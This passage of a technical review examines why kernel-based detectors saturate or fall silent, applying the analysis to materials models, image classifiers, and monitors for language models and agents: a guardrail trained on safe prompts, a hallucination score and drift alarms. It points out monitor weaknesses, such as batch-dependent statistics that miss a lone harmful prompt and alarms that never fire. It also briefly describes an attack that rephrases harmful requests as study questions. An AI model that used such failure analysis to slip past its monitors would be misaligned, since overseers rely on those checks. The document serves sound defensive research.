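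On ImageNet, this lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR95 by 5.65% on near-OOD images and left results on far-OOD images the same or slightly better. The "near" images came from iNaturalist. On the three networks that Müller and Hein report in detail, iNaturalist was the easiest of the five OOD sets for normalised Mahalanobis, with an FPR95 of 1.3% to 3.1%. The gain may therefore be weak evidence of improvement on difficult inputs.

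### Fifteen detectors on materials models

Most of this research uses image classifiers, and results are much worse on a benchmark from materials science. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors on graph neural networks that represent a crystal as a set of linked atoms and predict properties such as stiffness. They withheld one kind of material at a time, such as carbides or cubic crystals, and trained on the rest. Combining five prediction tasks, four network designs and 15 ways of dividing the materials gave 264 usable settings, and they ran nearly all of these with three random seeds.

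| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the nearest training example | 53.1% |
| Gaussian kernel density | 51.8% |
| Mahalanobis, fitted to clusters | 51.3% |
| Nearest neighbours (k = 20), normalised lengths | 51.2% |
| Kernel PCA with a Gaussian kernel | 51.2% |
| One-class support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | 49.6% |
| Classifier trained on labelled OOD examples | 54.3% |

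All the detectors were close to chance. Saturation can't be the main reason, because the plain distances did about as badly as the Gaussian kernels.

Yu and colleagues used the classifier in the last row to measure how much information about the shift the features contained. It needs labelled OOD examples, so it isn't a practical detector. On the refractive index and shear modulus tasks, it averaged about 60% and came close to 100% in some settings, while the 15 detectors averaged about 52%. Those features held information that the detectors missed, although the best detector came within four points of the classifier. On the other three tasks, the classifier was also at chance, so no detector could be expected to do well.

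One of those three tasks was predicting bulk modulus, a different measure of stiffness. It had as many materials as the shear modulus task and the same 15 divisions, but the classifier averaged 49% instead of 60%. Whether the network's features kept the difference seems to have depended on what the network learned to predict. It is surprising that networks that receive a crystal's elements as input would lose all trace of them, so this result needs replication.

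Many of the withheld groups may also have been similar to materials the network already knew. In 111 of the 264 settings, the network predicted the withheld materials' properties at least as accurately as those of familiar materials. In the other 153, AUROC tended to be higher where the network's errors grew more on the withheld materials.

### Detectors under different networks and training

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 OOD detection scores on image classifiers. They tested a vision transformer and a convolutional network, VGG-13, which they trained with three different methods. The familiar images came from four datasets. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the familiar images in CLIP's feature space. This is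 more objective than using the usual labels, but CLIP's distances may not match those in the network being tested.

For each group, they identified the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best. On VGG-13, scores based on the network's raw class outputs did best for near-OOD images, and scores that use the geometry of the features became more competitive as images got farther from the familiar data. On the vision transformer, the reconstruction error from kernel PCA was among the best for middle-distance images with three of the four familiar datasets. For far images, other measures of what a reconstruction misses were often among the best.

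Length normalisation improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but the normalised distance was still rarely among the best scores. On ImageNet networks, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other score, while the ordinary version was best in 6%.

The results also depended on how tightly each network's training features clustered around their class centres. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used measurements of this kind on VGG-13 to predict a shortlist of good detectors for another convolutional network, ResNet-18, without any OOD data. The best detector on the shortlist came much closer to the best available than any fixed choice did. On vision transformers and a wider set of ImageNet networks, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones of the same size.

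### What these comparisons leave open

Neither study tests whether a detector can tell near-OOD inputs from far-OOD ones. Yu and colleagues don't rank their OOD groups by distance, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compare each group only with familiar images. A detector that gives every far input the same score could therefore do well in both studies.

Neither study isolates the effect of a kernel's tail, because the detectors also differ in their reference points, normalisation and bandwidth. Comparing detectors by name can be misleading. On normalised features, cosine similarity ranks inputs exactly as distance to the single nearest neighbour does, and so does the largest Gaussian similarity, apart from rounding. A Gaussian detector that used this score would therefore have tied for first place with the cosine detector in *MOOD*. The Laplacian kernel performed at chance on raw ImageNet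 features despite its heavier tail, but it also used a different distance measure.

A fair test would compare kernels using the same features, reference points, distance and method of combining similarities, with each bandwidth set so that a typical pair of familiar inputs has the same similarity under every kernel. It would also report the AUROC for separating near-OOD from far-OOD inputs. With kernel sums, the inverse multiquadric should do better than the Gaussian on this measure when rounding or noise hides the Gaussian's small values. It should do worse at ordinary OOD detection when some familiar classes are small and far from the rest.

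## What does saturation mean for language-model monitors and drift alarms?

In most of the detectors described so far, a similarity of 0 raises an alarm. Systems that monitor language models often use the Gaussian kernel less directly, so a similarity of 0 can cause a constant false alarm or suppress a real one, depending on what the system computes before and after the kernel.

### A guardrail that learns only from safe prompts

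A guardrail is a filter that checks a language model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. Most guardrails learn from examples of harmful text, so they can miss new kinds of attack. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) treats safety as OOD detection instead. Its system, T3, stores about 40,000 safe prompts and flags new prompts that differ from them.

Three text encoders each turn a prompt into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and T3 scales every embedding to length 1. It then looks at neighbourhoods. Around each stored prompt it draws a ball that reaches to that prompt's k-th nearest stored neighbour. Around each new prompt it draws a ball that reaches to the k-th nearest of the other new prompts in the batch. Four statistics describe how the two sets of balls overlap:

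- Precision is 1 if the new prompt lies inside at least one stored prompt's ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of stored prompts' balls that contain the new prompt, divided by k times the number of stored prompts.
- Recall is the share of stored prompts that lie inside the new prompt's ball.
- Coverage is 1 if at least one stored prompt lies inside the new prompt's ball, and 0 otherwise.

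With three encoders, this gives twelve numbers per prompt. A one-class support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel learns which combinations of these numbers are normal for safe prompts. A second version of T3 uses a mixture of Gaussians instead.

The table gives results for the support vector machine version. Ganguly and colleagues count harmful prompts as positive, so FPR95 here is the share of safe prompts that the system flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones. DuoGuard is a specialised safety classifier, and Perspective API is a commercial service that scores text for toxicity.

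| Benchmark | T3 AUROC | T3 FPR95 | DuoGuard FPR95 | Perspective API FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 99.4% | 2.0% | 75.2% | 51.7% |
| Davidson | 99.1% | 3.5% | 61.7% | 10.7% |
| CivilComments | 96.8% | 17.2% | 67.4% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench | 95.8% | 17.3% | 93.3% | 95.6% |
| BeaverTails | 60.8% | 87.6% | 80.6% | 84.3% |
| XSTest | 58.0% | 87.6% | 78.1% | 73.8% |

The paper calls DuoGuard the best baseline on OffensEval, where its false-alarm rate of 75.2% is 37 times T3's. But Perspective API did better than DuoGuard there, and its rate is about 26 times T3's. On Davidson, the best competitor's rate is three times T3's, and on CivilComments, Perspective API beat T3.

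The OffensEval result also mixes two differences, harmfulness and style. The harmful examples are social media posts, while the safe ones are instructions to an AI assistant. T3 could separate them by style alone, so it might flag a harmless post too. T3 was close to chance on the last two rows, which are a harder test because harmful requests there can be worded much like ordinary ones.

It did much better on HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful requests as study questions. Its AUROC was 98%, although the test had only 46 attack prompts. The encoder also matters, since T3's FPR95 on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to 41.1% with a larger, 4-billion-parameter embedding model.

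T3 is fast enough to check text while a model is still writing it. Ganguly and colleagues built it into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and had it check the output about every 20 tokens. This added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6.0% for 5,000. They used a very small language model, with 125 million parameters, because fast generation is more demanding for T3. They did not time T3 with a large model.

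### Detail lost before the kernel

A new prompt that is far from every stored prompt lies outside all of their balls, so its precision and density are 0. If the balls have a radius of 0.5, a prompt 0.6 from its nearest stored prompt and one 1.3 away both score 0 on each measure.

Recall and coverage depend on the rest of the batch. If at least k other new prompts are closer to the far prompt than any stored prompt is, its ball contains no stored prompts, and both statistics are 0. But if the far prompt is the only unfamiliar one in the batch, its ball must be large enough to reach the familiar ones, so it also contains stored prompts.

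The expected recall of a lone far prompt is exactly the same as a familiar prompt's. In a batch of n new prompts, the other n − 1 are familiar and come from the same source as the stored prompts, so their distances from the far prompt follow the same distribution as the stored prompts' distances. If a stored prompt is ranked with those n − 1 prompts by distance from the far prompt, it is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n, so its chance of being among the k nearest is k/n. Ganguly and colleagues use this symmetry argument for familiar prompts, but it works wherever the new prompt lies.

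| Statistic | Familiar prompt | Lone far prompt | Far prompt among many like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | usually 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Density | small but usually above 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall | k/n on average | k/n on average | 0 |
| Coverage | usually 1 | usually 1 | 0 |

In the last column, all twelve numbers are 0 for every prompt, so the support vector machine gives every prompt the same score. A wider bandwidth, more precise arithmetic or a logarithm can't separate the prompts. The kernel is not saturated, because every statistic lies between 0 and 1. A vector of twelve zeros is only √6 (about 2.4) from a familiar vector with a precision and coverage of 1 for all three encoders. With a bandwidth of 1, their similarity would be 0.05, so the score stays well above −ρ, the value a one-class support vector machine approaches far from its training data.

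The mixture version can also lose detail when T3 passes its scores through a sigmoid, which squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 for scores above about 37 in 64-bit arithmetic and above about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic.

The difference between a lone far prompt and a group of them also affects detection. Ganguly and colleagues tested the statistics separately on four datasets. FPR95 was 21% to 35% with precision and density alone, 0.1% to 3.9% with recall and coverage alone, and 0.1% to 1.6% with all four. Most of the accuracy therefore came from recall and coverage, the two statistics that depend on the batch.

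A benchmark contains many harmful prompts from one source, which favours statistics such as recall and coverage. In ordinary use, one harmful prompt may arrive among many harmless ones, and recall and coverage would then look normal. The 21% to 35% range is probably a better guide to that case. Testing T3 on batches with a single harmful prompt would show whether it is.

An engineer could record each prompt's distance to its nearest stored neighbour alongside the T3 score, and use that distance to rank flagged prompts. Replacing T3 with the distance would be a mistake, because a plain nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of only 80.3% on OffensEval.

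### A hallucination score that falls to zero

A language model hallucinates when it gives an answer that is false or that its source text does not support. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) proposes that when a model hallucinates, its internal activations for the answer depend less on its activations for the prompt. The paper's detector, HIDE, measures this dependence and flags an answer when the dependence is low.

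HIDE picks up to 20 important tokens (words or parts of words) from the prompt and the same number from the answer. It takes the activations for these tokens from a middle layer of the model and computes two tables of Gaussian similarities. K holds the similarities between pairs of prompt tokens, and L those between pairs of answer tokens. Both have zeros on the diagonal, so a token's similarity to itself doesn't count. With n tokens on each side, the score is

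(1/n²) · [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σ Kᵢⱼ)(Σ Lᵢⱼ)/n² − (2/n) Σ KᵢⱼLⱼₗ]

This is a modified form of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a standard kernel measure of dependence. HSIC takes paired observations, such as the height and weight of the same person. HIDE selects the prompt tokens and answer tokens separately, so its pairs are not naturally linked in this way.

Each term in the formula multiplies a similarity between prompt tokens by one between answer tokens. If the bandwidth is too small, these similarities go to 0, and so does the score. HIDE flags an answer as a hallucination when its score is low, so it would flag every answer, including correct ones.

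The size of the effect is easy to see if all pairs of prompt tokens have the same similarity a and all pairs of answer tokens the same similarity b. The formula then simplifies to

score = ab · (n − 1)/n²

| Tokens on each side | All similarities equal to 1 | All pairs 1σ apart | All pairs 3σ apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.092 | 0.000031 |
| 6 | 0.139 | 0.051 | 0.000017 |
| 14 | 0.066 | 0.024 | 0.000008 |
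| 20 | 0.048 | 0.017 | 0.000006 |

Chatterjee and colleagues found that the best threshold averaged about 0.12. When all pairs are one bandwidth apart, every score in the table is already below that threshold. Lowering the threshold would help only until the similarities underflow.

The HIDE paper's experiments fit this prediction. On Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, detection was stable for γ between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³ (bandwidths from about 22,000 down to 22) but got much worse once γ reached 0.1 (a bandwidth of 2.2). The paper attributes the decline to overfitting, but HIDE has no training step, so kernel similarities shrinking toward zero are a simpler explanation.

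### When every similarity is close to 1

In the stable range, a very wide bandwidth makes all similarities close to 1, so the score is close to (n − 1)/n², which depends only on the number of tokens. The paper's six example answers from Llama-3-8B all have scores within 0.001 of this value.

| Question | Answer | Tokens on each side | (n − 1)/n² | HIDE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*? | Heath Ledger | 2 | 0.250 | 0.249 |
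| What is the Japanese share index called? | The Nikkei | 4 | 0.188 | 0.187 |
| Which college do the Bruins belong to? | The University of California, Los Angeles | 6 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| Who played Solomon in *Little House on the Prairie*? | Jonathan Gilbert | 14 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Who was the man behind The Chipmunks? | Ross Bagdasarian, Sr. | 14 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Who cannot commit civil disobedience? | Someone who is not a citizen of the country | 19 | 0.050 | 0.049 |

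The table shortens some questions and answers. In these examples, the activations had almost no effect on the score. With a threshold of 0.12, the formula accepts answers with two to seven selected tokens and flags all others. HIDE flagged the Chipmunks answer even though it was correct. The reference answer, "David Seville", was Bagdasarian's stage name.

Other results in the paper also suggest that the similarities are nearly constant. The scores range from 0 to 0.25, the largest value the token formula can produce. A more standard version of HSIC, in which constant similarities cancel out, gave scores no higher than 2.74 × 10⁻¹¹. HIDE's version doesn't cancel them because Chatterjee and colleagues replaced n − 1, n − 2 and n − 3 with n in the usual formula so that it would work for very short answers.

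This could also explain why so few design choices mattered. Chatterjee and colleagues tried nine kernels and found similar accuracy for all but the polynomial one. Changing the layer or replacing the selected tokens with a mathematical summary of all the tokens also had little effect. If the score mostly reflects the number of tokens, none of these choices would change it much.

HIDE nevertheless separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Its AUROC for Llama-3-8B averaged 72.8% over four question-answering datasets, compared with 45.6% for perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty, and 68.1% for the best method that generates five answers and compares them. Across all the models, HIDE took about half as long as such multi-answer methods. Answer length may account for much of the separation. The tests count an answer as correct if it closely matches a reference answer, which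 is often only a few words long, so a rambling answer is less likely to match.

Single-token answers are the exception because the formula gives them a score of 0. HIDE therefore flagged the correct answer "Greece" to a question about where *Captain Corelli's Mandolin* is set. On TriviaQA, where many answers are this short, HIDE's AUROC for Llama-3-8B was 65.7%, compared with 81.1% for the best competing method.

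The paper's baselines do not include answer length. Adding it would show how much the activations contribute. A second check would compare HIDE scores only among answers with the same number of selected tokens, using a bandwidth near the median distance between activations.

### Detectors that keep the distance

*GEM* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use similarities to stored examples. Its detector is for agents that operate phones, computers and web browsers by reading screenshots and choosing where to tap or type. Such an agent can do damage if it follows an instruction it can't interpret correctly, for example by resetting a phone.

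GEM measures how far the agent's internal embedding of the screenshot and instruction is from the average training embedding. It fits a mixture of one-dimensional Gaussians to the training distances and accepts a new input if its distance lies within a set number of standard deviations of any component's centre.

Suppose the training distances form two groups, centred on 10 and 14, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a limit of three standard deviations, GEM accepts distances from 8.5 to 11.5 and from 12.5 to 15.5. It rejects inputs at distances of 30 and 300, which can still be used to rank them. The Gaussians only set the limits, so it doesn't matter that their densities are practically 0 at 30 and 300.

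However, a single distance doesn't measure direction. An input at a distance of 10 passes even if all the training data lies on the opposite side of the average.

In the main test, Wu and colleagues trained an agent on Android tasks and used eight other datasets as OOD data. GEM's accuracy was 100% on five of them and at least 89.5% on the other three. On average, its accuracy was 23.7 percentage points higher than that of the best rival method for each dataset. GEM added 0.05 seconds to a response time of 0.77 seconds. In a separate test, passing the steps GEM flagged to GPT-4o, a larger model, raised the share of correct actions from 49.4% to 58.8%.

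Perfect scores suggest that the datasets were easy to tell apart, perhaps from the look of the screenshots. GEM also depended heavily on the embedding model. It worked well with five of nine models, but with the other four its accuracy on the smartphone datasets was only 29% to 33%. Wu and colleagues note that two of those four had been trained on most of the smartphone data, so much of it was not new to them. They think the other two capture too little visual detail.

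Keeping the distance doesn't help if an earlier step has removed the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. Many text detectors average a text's token embeddings before measuring anything. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) show how this can fail with texts of two tokens. In familiar texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In unfamiliar texts, they lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance or kernel can separate the averages.

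Their detector learns which tokens to give more weight, then uses a squared distance. On a news-summarisation model, it lowered the average FPR95 (here, the share of OOD texts that the detector accepts) from 27.8% to 4.7%. On English-French translation, it lowered the average only from 77.1% to 70.4%.

### Comparing whole batches

A drift alarm checks whether recent inputs as a group still resemble a reference batch. It can reveal changes too small to notice in any single input. A common measure of the difference between the two groups is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

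It uses the implicit space described earlier, in which a Gaussian kernel turns each input x into a vector φ(x) of length 1. The MMD is the distance between the average vector of the reference batch X and that of the recent batch Y. Expanding the square gives

MMD² = (average similarity within X) + (average similarity within Y) − 2 · (average similarity between X and Y)

If both batches come from the same source, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to 0. If the batches are far apart, the average similarity between them goes to 0. MMD² then equals the sum of the two within-batch averages and no longer depends on how far apart the batches are.

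In the next table, the reference inputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the recent inputs follow the same distribution, shifted. The bandwidth is 1.

| Shift | Average similarity between batches | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.577 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.177 |
| 2 | 0.296 | 0.562 |
| 5 | 0.0090 | 1.137 |
| 10 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.155 |
| 50 | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁸² | 1.155 |

Beyond a shift of about 5, MMD² barely changes, so like 1 − k it can't show that a fault is getting worse.

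Taking the logarithm of the average similarity between the batches before it underflows recovers a distance, as with a kernel sum. That distance depends mostly on the closest pair of inputs from the two batches, so one unusual input can change it a lot. The plain distance between the batches' average feature vectors is a steadier measure of the size of the drift.

### A drift alarm that stays silent

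As with single inputs, a bandwidth that is too small does more harm than saturation at large distances. The usual unbiased estimate of MMD² leaves out each input's similarity to itself. If the remaining similarities are all 0, the estimate is also 0, which normally means nothing has changed.

This can easily happen with a network's features. In the earlier example with 2,048 features, a bandwidth of 1 made the similarity between any two familiar inputs exactly 0 in 64-bit arithmetic. The unbiased MMD² would be 0 for any two batches with those typical distances, even if one contained photographs and the other noise.

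A biased estimate, which includes each input's similarity to itself, is no better. Those similarities are all 1, so under saturation the estimate is 1/n + 1/m for batches of n and m inputs. For two batches of 100 inputs, it is 0.02 whether or not the inputs have changed.

Monitors often set their threshold with a permutation test. The software pools the two batches, divides the pool at random into two new batches and computes MMD² again. It repeats this many times and raises an alarm if the real value is higher than, say, 95% of the shuffled ones. When all similarities between different inputs are 0, every shuffle gives the same value as the real batches, so the alarm never goes off.

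If the similarities are tiny but not exactly 0, the test depends on the few closest pairs and has little power to detect a real change. The permutation test keeps the false-alarm rate low in either case, so a lack of alarms doesn't show that the bandwidth is suitable. An engineer has to test the monitor on a batch with a known change and check that it raises an alarm.

A value of 0 means opposite things for the two kinds of monitor, which is easy to overlook when one system contains both. If both use the same small bandwidth, a detector that scores single inputs by their kernel sum would flag every new input, while the drift alarm would flag nothing.

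### When drift tests fail for another reason

A test can have low power for reasons other than its bandwidth. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses batch tests to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered slightly to fool a model. Its experiments use image classifiers, but the same statistics apply to text embeddings.

An MMD test on a classifier's features detected adversarial images 91% of the time with batches of 100, 78% with batches of 50, and 59% with batches of 20. Zhou and colleagues say this drop persists even with carefully tuned kernels. They argue that adversarial examples mainly change how widely the features spread and how they respond to noise. MMD compares the average vectors of two batches, and those averages may hardly change.

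They therefore add two statistics. Variance discrepancy compares the spread of the two batches. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a batch is

V = 1 − (average similarity between different inputs in the batch)

The other statistic adds random noise to the inputs and compares how the features of the two batches vary in response. Combining the two statistics gave a power of nearly 100% against one set of attacks with batches of only ten images, at least 24.8% better than the rival tests.

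Variance discrepancy can saturate too. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 in the clean batch and 0.4 in the adversarial one, so V is 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. That difference disappears if the bandwidth is so narrow that all the similarities are 0, which makes V 1 for both batches, or so wide that they are all 1, which makes V 0 for both.

The average similarity within the reference batch helps explain why a test is weak. If it is close to 0, the bandwidth is too narrow, and if it is close to 1, the bandwidth is too wide. If it is well away from both, a larger batch or a different statistic is more likely to help than changing the bandwidth.

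An alarm from any of these tests still needs interpretation. Zhou and colleagues point out that the tests detect a difference in distribution, which a harmless change can cause. If a chatbot becomes popular in a new country, the language of its prompts may shift as much as it would under an attack.
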